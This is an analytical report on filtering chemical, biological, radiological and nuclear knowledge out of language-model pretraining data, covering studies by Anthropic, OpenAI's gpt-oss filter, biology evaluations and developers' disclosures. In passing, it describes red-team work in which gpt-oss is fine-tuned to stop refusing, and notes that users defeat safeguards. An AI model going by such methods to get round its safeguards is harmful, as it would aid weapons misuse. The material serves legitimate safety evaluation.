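The post describes work with the software company AE Studio on an alternative to filtering. It extends the removable parameters of Shilov and colleagues to several subjects. Each subject gets its own module, and only that module learns from text on the subject. A single training run with four modules yields 16 configurations, because each module can be on or off. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the gap between a module being on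 and off widened as the models grew.

Nuclear physics was one of the four subjects, so this work touches on a part of CBRN that WMDP leaves out. But nuclear physics is much broader than nuclear weapons, and the researchers measured how well the models predicted text and did not test what anyone could do with the knowledge.

### What the report discloses

Chen and colleagues describe their methods clearly enough that a reader can understand what they did. Measured against the nine items a study can publish, however, the account has large gaps:

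| Item | What Chen and colleagues published |
|---|---|
| Target definition | Rules about CBRN content; the post links to an example constitution but doesn't print the one used |
| Data sources | Not named |
| Classifier and labels | The type of classifier and a rough upper limit on its size; no description of its training data |
| Threshold | 0.939 for the chosen filter |
| Discarded fraction | Not given |
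| Replacement data | Drawn from a larger pool to match the number of examples |
| Model size and training tokens | "Medium"; no token count |
| Test results | Accuracy on hazardous questions for one pair of models; relative scores for the rest, mostly in charts |
| Code, data and models | None released |

The charts add trade-off curves that plot the loss of hazardous knowledge against each harmless ability at a range of thresholds. A developer can see from them that a stricter filter eventually starts to damage ordinary science. The charts don't fill the gaps in the table, though. Their captions describe classifier accuracy and relative performance, but not how much text the filter removed.

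For hazardous questions, readers can convert any point on a curve back into accuracy because the unfiltered model's accuracy is known: accuracy = 25% + 8.7% × score. The text does not give the unfiltered model's accuracy on MMLU or mathematics, which weakens the claim that filtering caused no significant drop there. If the unfiltered model was also close to guessing on ordinary chemistry and biology, the test could hardly have detected a loss.

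### What an outsider can redo

Using only the text and a calculator, anyone can recompute the 33% from the two accuracies and the guessing rate, work out the limits that an F1 score places on recall, and see that the stated error is too small to be ordinary sampling error. These checks show that the headline figure follows from the scores, but not whether the scores are right.

Because WMDP and MMLU are public, a researcher could, with more effort, generate similar test documents with another model, fine-tune a small classifier and filter a public corpus. This would test the general idea that a small fine-tuned classifier can remove some hazardous knowledge without obvious damage to the model, which Deep Ignorance already supports reasonably well. It wouldn't test Anthropic's result, because a different classifier on a different corpus could give a reduction of 15% or 60% without contradicting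 anything in the post.

Outsiders cannot check any of the experiment's specifics, including the two accuracies, the F1 scores, the samples of flagged text that the team read and the finding that filtering left harmless abilities intact. Anthropic has little obvious reason to invent a 2.9-point drop, and the unflattering result for the prompted classifier suggests that the team reported what they found. But even if every number in the post is accurate, readers cannot tell how much text the filter discarded, which is the first thing another developer would need to know before copying it.

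## OpenAI's filtering claim for gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, two weeks before Anthropic's report, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Anyone can download and test them, whereas Anthropic released no models from its experiment. But Chen and colleagues at Anthropic trained an unfiltered comparison model and reported its score. OpenAI has published no such comparison for gpt-oss and describes its filter in only a few sentences.

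### Three descriptions of one filter

OpenAI writes in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from its 2024 model GPT-4o. The launch announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), states more briefly that OpenAI removed "certain harmful data" related to CBRN.

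Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) give the third description in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a companion paper about misuse. They repeat the model card's claim and add that OpenAI downsampled several biology-related datasets by a factor of about two. Neither the announcement nor the model card's section on pretraining data mentions the downsampling.

Downsampling is a much milder measure than filtering, because it only reduces how much of a certain kind of text the model is trained on. OpenAI could have dropped half the documents in each dataset. If it planned several passes over a dataset, it could instead have halved the number of passes, which would have kept every document in training. Wallace and colleagues don't explain which method OpenAI used, which datasets it downsampled or how large they were.

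### What OpenAI said about the filter in 2024

OpenAI reused an older filter, so the fullest description should be in *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which covers the filter in one bullet point. According to the card, OpenAI used its Moderation API and "safety classifiers" to remove data that could contribute to harmful content or information hazards, such as child sexual abuse material, hateful content, violence and CBRN.

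Outside developers can use the Moderation API to flag harmful text, so it is the one part of the filter that outsiders can try. But OpenAI doesn't say which version it ran on the training data or what score led it to remove a document. It also doesn't say whether the Moderation API or the unnamed classifiers filtered CBRN text.

In 2024, OpenAI described filtering as an additional layer of defence. It wrote that most effective testing and mitigation happens after pretraining, because filtering alone "cannot address nuanced and context-specific harms".

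The 2024 list did not emphasize biology, but a year later OpenAI described hazardous biosecurity knowledge as the main target of the same filter. Perhaps the filter's CBRN part had always caught mostly biology text, OpenAI set a stricter threshold for biology in gpt-oss, or only the description changed.

A reused filter may discard a different share of a new corpus than it did of the original. GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023 and included paywalled material from commercial partners. The gpt-oss models have a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, and OpenAI describes their data as text focused on science, engineering, mathematics, coding and general knowledge. A biology filter will usually catch more in a corpus with more science. OpenAI did not report the fraction discarded for GPT-4o or gpt-oss, and a figure for GPT-4o would have been only a rough guide to gpt-oss.

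### The nine items

Here is what OpenAI has disclosed about gpt-oss, measured against the nine items a filtering study can publish:

| Item | Status | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| Target definition | Partly given | Harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge; no rule for what counts |
| Data sources | Partly given | Mostly English text with a few broad subjects; no named sources |
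| Classifier and labels | Partly given | The GPT-4o filters, meaning the Moderation API and unnamed classifiers; nothing on labels |
| Threshold | Missing | |
| Discarded fraction | Missing | Only the roughly twofold downsampling of several unnamed datasets |
| Replacement data | Missing | |
| Model size and training tokens | Partly given | Exact sizes; "trillions" of tokens |
| Test results | Partly given | Many results for the filtered models; no unfiltered comparison model |
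| Code, data and models | Partly given | Weights of both models; no training data and no filter |

OpenAI publishes no numbers about the filter, though it gives precise figures for other aspects of the models. It lists the parameters of gpt-oss-120b by component, adding up to 116.83 billion, and reports that training took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips.

OpenAI also doesn't say whether it used an annealing stage or, if it did, whether the filter covered that data.

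### The comparison with o4-mini

In a paragraph headed "Impact of filtering bio-related data", Wallace and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of OpenAI's changes to the biology data by comparing gpt-oss-120b with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained without the downsampling. The two models have similar general abilities. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b scored 80.1% on a test of PhD-level science questions and 97.9% on the 2025 edition of a mathematics competition, while o4-mini scored 81.4% and 99.5%.

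Both models would normally refuse some of the biology questions, so the team gave o4-mini the same extra training to reduce refusals that it had given gpt-oss. If the downsampling had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse on biology than its general scores would predict, but it did about as well as o4-mini. Wallace and colleagues concluded that pretraining filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

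That conclusion covers more than they tested. The gap between the two models on any biology test has at least two parts:

o4-mini's score − gpt-oss's score = effect of the downsampling + effect of all other differences

The comparison tests the CBRN filter only if OpenAI applied it to one model and not the other. The paper mentions downsampling as the difference in their biology data and doesn't say whether o4-mini's data was also filtered. If it was, the filter could have had a large effect on both models that the comparison wouldn't show. The team's chart caption is more accurate than the paragraph because it concludes only that the downsampling had no substantial effect.

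Even a perfect comparison might not have detected the downsampling. A model's error tends to fall slowly with more text, as it does with more compute. With the same illustrative exponent of 0.1, halving the text would raise the error by only about 7% (2^0.1 ≈ 1.07). OpenAI writes in the caption that gpt-oss had half as much biology-related pretraining data, but in the main text only that it downsampled several datasets. If ordinary web pages outside those datasets also contained biology, the real reduction was less than half.

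The effect of "all other differences" is also hard to estimate. Wallace and colleagues in effect assume that two models with similar general scores should have similar biology scores, but the same assumption fails for health, a related subject. On HealthBench, a test of realistic health conversations, OpenAI reports 57.6% for gpt-oss-120b and 50.1% for o4-mini. On the harder version, the scores are 30.0% and 17.5%. It seems unlikely that less biology text made gpt-oss better at answering health questions, so these gaps of 7.5 and 12.5 points probably have another cause. The filters in Deep Ignorance lowered biology scores by about 7 to 12 points, and the other differences between gpt-oss and o4-mini could easily hide an effect of that size.

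Wallace and colleagues also suggest that, because halving the biology data had so little effect, an attacker may not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology text. But in their limitations section, they write that restoring the documents removed by the CBRN filter might add to the model's abilities. Both could be true, since the downsampled datasets may have held mostly ordinary biology, while the removed documents may have held the more useful hazardous material. The team did not try either kind of training.

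### What the biology tests measured

OpenAI's argument for releasing gpt-oss did not depend on the filter. The company tested whether a skilled attacker could bring the model up to its "High" capability level, which includes giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing, then trained it further on biology tasks with access to a web browser. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that this version did not reach the High level.

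OpenAI shows most of the models' biology scores in charts and describes the results in words. The table compares them with scores from human experts.

| Test | Expert score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | about 20% | Released gpt-oss scores about 0% because it refuses; the fine-tuned version beats the experts |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | All models above the experts; o3 highest |
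| ProtocolQA, finding errors in published lab protocols | 42% (median) | All models below the experts; o3 highest |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | All models between the two expert scores; o3 highest |
| TroubleshootingBench, finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | All models below the experts; o3 highest |

Wallace and colleagues report that the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3, a stronger closed model from OpenAI, by one point on tacit knowledge. In the model card, o3 ranks first. The results probably differ because Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, while the model card covers the released one.

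OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, three open-weight models from other developers. On most tests, at least one of them matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss did significantly better than all three, even before the extra biology training. That result would be surprising if the filter had seriously damaged the model's knowledge of biology. But gpt-oss is a strong reasoning model, and reasoning may be enough to spot a badly performed step in a protocol.

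These tests are poor measures of a pretraining filter. In many of them gpt-oss could browse the web, so it could look up facts missing from its weights. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the fine-tuned version's improvement in biology to the browser and the training against refusals. Most of the tests also involve diagnosing a failed experiment or judging a procedure, whereas a filter acts most directly on factual recall, which is where O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering.

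The tests can also be short. OpenAI scored the models on 52 TroubleshootingBench questions, one for each lab protocol in the set, so a score near 36.4% has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. Even if some of this error cancels when the models are compared, a single test of this size could miss a fairly large effect.

OpenAI doesn't list WMDP among its biology tests. Wallace and colleagues instead used WMDP's biology and chemistry questions to train the fine-tuned version. OpenAI's results therefore can't be compared, even loosely, with those of O'Brien and colleagues or Anthropic. An outsider could run WMDP on the released models, preferably in the fill-in version, but would get a score only for the filtered model. A high score would show that the filter had let a lot through, but a low one would be harder to interpret because the model might be refusing to answer.

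All five tests in the table concern biology, so they provide no evidence about the chemical, radiological and nuclear parts of the CBRN filter.

### What outside testers found

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested gpt-oss for OpenAI before the release. On its four text-only tests, the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. It also tried longer design tasks and probed the model by hand. According to OpenAI, SecureBio found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally stronger than DeepSeek's model but less reliable and thorough than o3.

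Two of SecureBio's tests could provide weak evidence about the filter. One covers the knowledge needed to work with pathogens chosen by experts, and the other covers basic methods in molecular biology. A well-aimed filter should lower the first score much more than the second. If gpt-oss trailed o3 by ten points on pathogens and by one on basic methods, the filter would be a plausible cause. The evidence would be weak because o3 may have had the same filter and the two models differ in many other ways. Wallace and colleagues chart the results but discuss only the average.

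SecureBio, the AI testing organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang also assessed the fine-tuning method as outside reviewers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. None of the recommendations OpenAI summarises concerns the pretraining filter. But OpenAI gave the reviewers unpublished details of its fine-tuning data, and it could let them check the filter privately on similar terms by sharing the fraction of pretraining data the filter discarded and a sample of the removed documents.

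### How Greenblatt and O'Brien read the results

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote in an online post that he saw no substantial drop in performance on any biology task, including those where he would have hoped for one. His main example was SecureBio's virology test, because he thought a good filter would remove virology text and greatly lower the score. He guessed that the filter did very little but put the chance of a big effect at about 40%.

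The evidence supports this wide spread of belief. The virology result is evidence against a broad filter that removed most virology. It is weaker evidence against a narrow filter, because the test covers troubleshooting experiments, and such a filter might be designed to keep the ordinary laboratory knowledge this requires. Greenblatt called the filter one big source of uncertainty in judging the model. He thought there was perhaps a 25% chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect meet OpenAI's High threshold for CBRN, although OpenAI had concluded that it did not.

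One reader replied that gpt-oss does much worse on unusual or private tests than on well-known ones, and often scores below o4-mini on them. If so, comparing the two models is even less informative, because the general scores used to match them overstate what gpt-oss can do.

Kyle O'Brien was pleased that OpenAI had acknowledged filtering as part of its safety measures, but he thought it had given too few details to support strong conclusions about whether filtering works. He said OpenAI hadn't disclosed how much effort it put in, how much data it removed or how sophisticated the pipeline was, and he expected that a company could share far more without giving away trade secrets. Although he had been studying the field, O'Brien hadn't known that OpenAI filtered GPT-4o's data, and he found it interesting that the company was using the "same" pipeline a year later.

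After Anthropic published its experiment, O'Brien wrote that the positive results from both teams were hard to reconcile with "OpenAI's negative results". He did not say which results he meant. The best candidate is the o4-mini comparison, the only place where Wallace and colleagues assess the effect of changing the biology data. If he meant that comparison, the findings hardly conflict. Deep Ignorance and Anthropic compared models trained with and without a filter, while OpenAI compared two different products and tested a partial reduction in some biology datasets. OpenAI's negative result applies to downsampling and provides almost no evidence about the CBRN filter.

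### Later open-weight models

OpenAI's later open-weight releases do not appear to add any information about the filter. In October 2025, it released two models called gpt-oss-safeguard, which sort text according to a policy that the user supplies. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes them as versions of gpt-oss fine-tuned without any additional biology or cybersecurity data, so they inherit any effects of the filter on gpt-oss's pretraining. OpenAI refers readers to the original model card for details of their development and applies its earlier worst-case estimates to them.

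Privacy Filter, which followed in 2026, is a small model that labels individual tokens in text. OpenAI says it started as an ordinary language model with its own pretraining, so OpenAI could have made a new statement about the data. In a Hugging Face request titled *Add data attribution section for AI transparency*, a user points out that the model card there doesn't list the datasets used for training or evaluation. The omission matters less here because the model labels text rather than answering questions. As of April 2026, OpenAI still presented the two gpt-oss models on its Hugging Face page as its new open-weight language models.

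### The release that would settle it

The clearest evidence would come from a second version of gpt-oss-20b, trained the same way but without the filter or the downsampling. Testing both models on the same biology questions, without a browser, would show the combined effect of the two measures. A third model, with the downsampling but no filter, would separate their effects. O'Brien and colleagues released a matched set like this for their own filters. To keep refusal training from confusing the results, OpenAI could stop training the comparison models after pretraining and also release the filtered base model.

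OpenAI could easily afford to train a twin, though the expense would be high for most outsiders. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b took almost ten times fewer chip-hours than the larger model, or a little over 210,000. At the roughly $7 per chip-hour implied by O'Brien and colleagues' computing contract, the twin would cost about $1.5 million. Wallace and colleagues assumed that a capable attacker might spend a seven-figure sum on computing, so the comparison would cost about as much as the attack they were simulating. Outsiders can't train the twin because they don't have the corpus.

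An unfiltered version of gpt-oss would be no more dangerous than the released model if the filter did very little, but it would be more dangerous if the filter worked well. In that case, OpenAI would have good reason to keep the unfiltered weights private. It could still test both models internally and publish the scores, or let a group such as SecureBio test them under supervision. Readers would have to trust OpenAI or the testers, but they would have a measurement of what the filter did.

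Disclosing the fraction of data discarded would also help, and would take only one line in a model card. In Deep Ignorance, a filter that removed 0.94% of pretraining documents achieved around 60% of the blocklist's effect. If OpenAI's filter removed a hundredth of that share of documents, Greenblatt's guess that it did very little would be much more plausible.

OpenAI could also train gpt-oss on the removed documents, an experiment that Wallace and colleagues mention in their limitations. A large gain in biology scores would suggest that the documents contained knowledge the model lacked. The test would need a control, since almost any model improves on a subject after further training on it, even on text it has already seen. OpenAI could train o4-mini on the same documents as a control, but that would be informative only if o4-mini had already seen them in pretraining, and OpenAI would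 have to disclose whether it had.

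## What developers say about filtering in their deployed models

Developers usually describe their filtering in a short passage on training data in a system card or technical report. They attach no experiment, so a reader has little evidence beyond the wording. OpenAI's few sentences about gpt-oss name the hazard that its filter was meant to remove, but the statements by OpenAI, Anthropic and a newer company called Reflection about their 2026 models don't.

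### Beam: precise about quality, vague about harm

Reflection released Beam, its first open-weight model, in November 2026. In the introduction to *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection writes that pretraining "filtered harmful content and PII" (personally identifiable information). The only categories it goes on to name are duplicates, personal data and sexual or similar material, and its plan to detect individual harms in future suggests that it did not filter Beam's data for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) content.

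Reflection is far more exact about filtering for quality. It started with 245 billion web pages and removed exact duplicates, which left 97 billion, so this step discarded 60% of the pages. It also checked what a standard set of quality rules would have done to the technical web text in its final corpus. The rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in each technical subject, about 1.8 trillion in all. To compare quality filters, Reflection had a model grade sample pages from 0 to 4 and calculated

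efficiency = (average grade of kept text − average grade of all text) ÷ share of tokens removed

A filter that removes 10% of the tokens and raises the average grade from 2.0 to 2.1 has an efficiency of 1, while removing text at random has an expected efficiency of 0. The same formula would describe a weapons filter well if the model graded pages for hazard instead of quality. Reflection publishes neither a comparable measure for its safety filtering nor the fraction of text discarded.

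The company also had a way to measure what a safety filter does to a model. Before training Beam, it tested proposed changes on a series of smaller models, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters (the ones a model uses for any one token). It scored each change by

compute efficiency = compute the unchanged recipe needs for the same error ÷ compute used

Rathi and Radford's result fits this formula. Their strictest filter had a compute efficiency of about 1/7,000 on medical text, its target. A filter should have a low compute efficiency on its target and, ideally, one near 1 on everything else. Reflection writes that every change to the pretraining recipe, including the data mix, had to go through these tests. If that rule covered safety filtering, Reflection already has small models trained with and without the filter. Such models would have too little weapons knowledge for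 a comparison to show much loss there, but comparing them could show whether the filter harmed performance on ordinary science.

This matters for Beam because science, engineering and mathematics make up almost 24% of its training tokens. Beam was trained on that text 2.1 times on average, so a hazardous paper in it would typically have appeared about twice.

Reflection rates Beam's risk as "Limited" for both biological and chemical weapons, meaning that Beam adds no material risk compared with similar open-weight models. The rating is relative to models people can already download, so it could be correct whether or not a filter removed anything.

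### Anthropic names two methods and no subject

Anthropic (2026) summarises its models on its Transparency Hub website. In the October 2026 version, the entries for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 all mention "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". The same phrase appears in *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

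"Classification" here could describe the CBRN classifier in Anthropic's 2025 experiment or a tool that separates well-written pages from spam. Readers can't tell whether the filter from that experiment, or any other CBRN filter, was used on the data for these models.

For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic describes safeguards that operate while people use the model. It assumes that Sonnet 5.5 could give real help to a person with modest technical training who wanted to produce a known chemical or biological weapon, so it deploys the model with automated filters that try to detect and block requests for such help. If Anthropic did remove CBRN text from the pretraining data, it evidently didn't think this made the filters unnecessary.

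Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and limited Mythos 5 to vetted partners. A pretraining filter would have affected both models equally, so any difference in how much they help with biology comes from the added safeguards.

### OpenAI's wording has become shorter

In the sentence on training data in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI mentions filtering "including to reduce personal information" and names no other category. Elsewhere, OpenAI writes that its alignment improvements extend to "the composition of our pre-training data". This may well be important, but OpenAI presents it as a change to how the model behaves, not what it knows about weapons, and doesn't explain what it added or removed.

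OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives a little more detail. It describes more than 10 trillion tokens of text, "curated and filtered for quality and safety", and lists measures that OpenAI "may" use against illegal content: automated filtering, keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. It is unclear which of these OpenAI used. The list also covers only content that is illegal under European Union law. A published virology paper is normally legal, so a filter for illegal content would let through much of what a CBRN filter is meant to catch.

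The same summary describes training data that a CBRN filter would have needed to screen. OpenAI lists academic, research and patent repositories among its most relevant crawled sources. It also trained GPT-6 Astra on synthetic data from its earlier models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. A filter that covered only crawled pages would miss anything hazardous that those models wrote, and OpenAI doesn't say which sources its safety filtering covered.

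OpenAI described its filtering less specifically for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI used its Moderation API and safety classifiers to keep out harmful or sensitive content, and gives sexual content involving a minor as its example. In 2024, OpenAI named the same tools for GPT-4o, but its list of targets then included CBRN. Just two days before the GPT-5 card came out, OpenAI wrote in the gpt-oss model card that it had reused GPT-4o's CBRN filters.

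OpenAI therefore had a CBRN filter when it released GPT-5, and it would be a little surprising if it used the filter for only one of the two models. But it could have had reason to treat them differently, since it can monitor how people use GPT-5 but not how they use a model they have downloaded. The shorter wording for GPT-6 Astra is weak evidence either way, because a company can change its description or its pipeline without changing the other.

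The table lists what the developers write about filtering when they describe each model's training data.

| Model | Date | What the developer names | CBRN named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | November 2026 | Duplicates, personal data, sexual material; "harmful content" in the introduction | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Opus 5.5 | September and October 2026 | Two methods, no category | No |
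| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Personal data, illegal content, "safety" | No |
| Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Two methods, no category | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Personal data, harmful or sensitive content | No |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | Harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | Child sexual abuse material, hateful content, violence, CBRN | Yes |

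A developer with a "no" in the last column may still have removed the text. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of the researchers behind Deep Ignorance, made this point about private AI companies in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025): "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it."

### A judgement from 2025 that still holds

In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues cited six documents in which Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned filtering harmful content out of pretraining data. They concluded that none gave precise details of what or how much the developer had filtered, how it had done so, or how it had evaluated the result.

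The 2026 statements are no more informative than the earlier ones. Reflection comes closest to defining what it filters, because it names its categories, but it leaves "harmful content" undefined. OpenAI lists types of tool that it may have used. None of the three companies says how much data its safety filtering removed or reports a test of whether the filtering worked. The closest figure in any of their statements is OpenAI's remark that it roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, but that describes downsampling rather than filtering.

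Developers' statements have become less informative in one respect. The six documents from 2025, including Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, mentioned harmful content. But the phrase Anthropic uses for its current models would also be true of a developer that filtered only for quality.

Naming the category matters because filters for different kinds of harm can have different effects. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies that filtered toxic and other generally harmful text out of pretraining data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour than the unfiltered ones. They suggest that toxicity is a tendency, which a model can show without precise knowledge and may need to understand in order to avoid, whereas scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents that a filter can remove. This hypothesis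 fits the results so far. If it is right, readers who are told only that a developer filtered "harmful content" cannot predict whether the filter made the model safer.

### Fifty-five technical reports

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed how developers describe the filters they use to reduce harm. They collected 47 technical reports on models from six public rankings and searched each for the words "data", "filter", "quality", "toxic", "bias", "hate" and "stereotype". They found 13 more papers by following references in the relevant passages. They give the total as 55, not 60, most likely because they left out the five added papers that describe datasets or a sampling method rather than a language model.

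The paper's table lists 37 models, usually only the newest of each family, under eight filtering strategies and a ninth group for models whose reports mention none. Ten are in this "not mentioned" group, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2, Mixtral and an early version of Claude. Another 14 appear only under strategies for choosing good sources or removing low-quality text. The other 13 appear under toxicity classifiers, word lists, blocked websites, human involvement or a company's own safety policy.

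None of the eight strategies concerns weapons, partly because Stranisci and Hardmeier were studying harm to groups vulnerable to discrimination and chose their search words accordingly. They also listed only one model per family, so they could miss a relevant statement. For example, GPT-4 is in the "not mentioned" group and GPT-4o isn't in the table, although OpenAI named CBRN filtering in the GPT-4o card. The survey therefore can't establish how many developers filter for CBRN text, but it is better evidence of how little detail developers usually give.

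It also covers companies missing from the table above, though only through reports from 2023 and 2024, which may not describe what those companies do now:

- **Google** wrote that it filtered Gemini's data for harmful content "based on our policies". For Gemma, its smaller open-weight model, it mentioned heuristics and classifiers that remove "harmful or low-quality content".
- **Meta** detected toxic text in Llama 3's data but, according to the survey, didn't remove it. It used the labels in a later step.
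- **Chinese developers** varied. The reports for Qwen and Yi-Lightning describe toxicity classifiers, while the one for DeepSeek-V3 mentions no filtering for harm.

Stranisci and Hardmeier see a trend towards less disclosure. The developers of C4, an early web corpus, released both filtered and unfiltered versions, so anyone could compare the two. More recently, most developers have released neither their filtering scripts nor the results, though there are exceptions such as the open model OLMo. The 2026 statements from Anthropic and OpenAI fit this trend.

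The second half of their study shows that a phrase like "filtered for quality and safety" can describe filters with very different effects. They ran seven existing filters on samples of web pages and measured the share of mentions of named people that each one removed, for four groups defined by gender and origin. Depending on the filter and the group, the five filters for offensive language removed between 0.11% and 4.2% of the mentions, and the two quality filters removed between 11% and 45%. The harshest filter for offensive language removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men, a difference that a one-line description would not reveal.

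### What an Anthropic employee wrote about filtering

The most informative statement about Anthropic's current view of CBRN filtering is in a January 2026 post on X, not in a system card. The post is by Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic and wrote about the company's work as "we". Wei explained why Anthropic had looked into filtering for chemical and biological weapons and decided that it wasn't the right fit.

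Wei acknowledged the main advantage of filtering, which is that a model without weapons knowledge can't help someone who tricks it or steals its weights. But removing only very specific information directly related to the weapons had relatively small effects on what the models could do. Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved them, but probably only by removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would be much less useful to scientists.

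Wei also expected the problem to get worse as models do research with tools instead of relying on what they learned in training. Anthropic had also tried filtering data that teaches this skill, and found that it didn't give enough assurance against misuse. The company preferred its Constitutional Classifiers, which it can update when someone finds a new way around them. Wei did not rule out filtering for other subjects, such as research papers on how to control AI systems, where less would be lost by removing the text.

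This short post is a first-hand account by someone in a position to know, but it gives no figures, and the writer works on the kind of safeguard that Anthropic chose instead. It deserves more weight than an outsider's guess about Anthropic's pipeline but less than a published experiment, because nobody can check how small "relatively small" was.

Very little may have changed since August 2025, when Chen and colleagues gave a positive impression of filtering. Their 33% relative reduction was a drop of 2.9 percentage points in accuracy, which a person could fairly call either a third of the measurable knowledge or a relatively small effect. Wei may also have had other tests in mind. A multiple-choice score mostly measures recall, whereas a company worried about misuse would want to know how much a model can help someone carry out a whole project when they also have a search engine.

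### The questions that Kyle O'Brien asked

O'Brien welcomed Wei's post but replied that the field needed more evidence before changing its mind in either direction. Speaking personally and not for EleutherAI or the AI Security Institute, O'Brien listed what Wei had left out:

1. How did the loss of dangerous abilities compare with the loss of neighbouring dual-use knowledge, measured against an unfiltered model?
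2. Was the filter a simple blocklist or a pipeline with several stages?
3. If neighbouring knowledge suffered, did Anthropic try to restore it with further training on safe text?
4. Did it replace the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects?
5. Were the tests like textbook questions, or did experts design tasks for models that act as agents?
6. Did Anthropic run these experiments, or extrapolate from simpler ones?

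The fourth question comes from experience with the Deep Ignorance models. O'Brien reported that replacing the flagged documents with "upsampled" general biology text had prevented most of the damage to the models' harmless knowledge. The published account of the models doesn't make clear how the team found enough documents to refill the annealing data. Upsampling usually means repeating text, so the team probably used some of the harmless documents more than once.

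The first question matters most to the disagreement. Wei's case depends on the claim that any filter broad enough to work damages a model's knowledge of ordinary science too much. O'Brien's team saw no notable loss on ordinary college-level biology, which suggests that a filter can be fairly precise. But their unfiltered model knew little to begin with, and they tested recall. Both could be right if narrow filters work on small models and factual questions but not on large models and practical tasks. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing, for each filter it tried, how much hazardous capability and how much ordinary scientific capability the model lost.

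### Other replies

Another participant in the discussion restated Wei's argument using the case of a perfect filter, one that removes all the dangerous knowledge and nothing else. A model with web access could still look that knowledge up. To prevent this, the developer would have to train the model not to look it up or monitor how people use the model, and a developer that could do either reliably wouldn't need the filter.

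The argument is sound if the other safeguard is reliable and stays in place. O'Brien pointed out in the same discussion that open-weight models don't meet that condition. Even for a model that stays on the developer's servers, O'Brien and colleagues had argued in the Deep Ignorance paper that prompt classifiers are unlikely to stop every attack, so a filter could still be useful as a second layer.

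Others doubted that a perfect filter is possible, since people once worked out the dangerous knowledge from more basic science and a capable enough model could presumably do the same. A reader had raised this worry under O'Brien's 2025 announcement of Deep Ignorance, suggesting that general physics, engineering principles and news stories might together contain enough to reconstruct what a filter removed. The reader asked whether the team had tried requesting such information indirectly. Small models that can't follow instructions are poorly suited to testing this.

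In one reply, a commenter claimed, without documentation, that Anthropic had filtered some CBRN text out of the data for Claude Opus 4, hoping to keep the model below the level of biological and chemical risk at which its rules require stricter protections. The commenter said that the model didn't end up conclusively below that level, and that Anthropic then looked at filtering for more capable models and found that it would have to remove too much biology and chemistry.

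The commenter gave no source, but parts of the story fit the public record. O'Brien and colleagues cite Anthropic's card for Opus 4 as one of several documents that mention harmful-content filtering. They also quote Anthropic's statement that it "could not rule out" that Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or make CBRN weapons. Neither point confirms what Anthropic intended the filter to achieve, or that it ran the later study. If the whole account is true, Anthropic has used a CBRN filter in a deployed model and judged the result, which is the information missing from its current statements.

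A more sceptical reader thought that Wei's post didn't describe a serious attempt. Several of its key sentences are predictions rather than results, about tools becoming more important or what further research would probably require. This reader suspected that Anthropic had moved on to cheaper methods. However, the cost of an experiment is unlikely to have been the obstacle. Another participant in the discussion estimated that training a 6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens would cost about $20,000. The Deep Ignorance computing contract implies a much higher cost of roughly $110,000 per run, but either sum is small for a company of Anthropic's size.

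To avoid the trade-off, O'Brien also proposed pretraining one model on filtered data and then making two versions of it. Nearly everyone would use the first, whose knowledge of biology might reach roughly the level of a first-year doctoral student. The developer would train the second further on the removed documents and offer it only to registered users such as biologists. Anthropic already divides its users in a similar way with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but both groups get the same weights, and the public version relies on added safeguards. Under O'Brien's plan, someone who defeated the public version's safeguards would gain access to much less of the hazardous knowledge.

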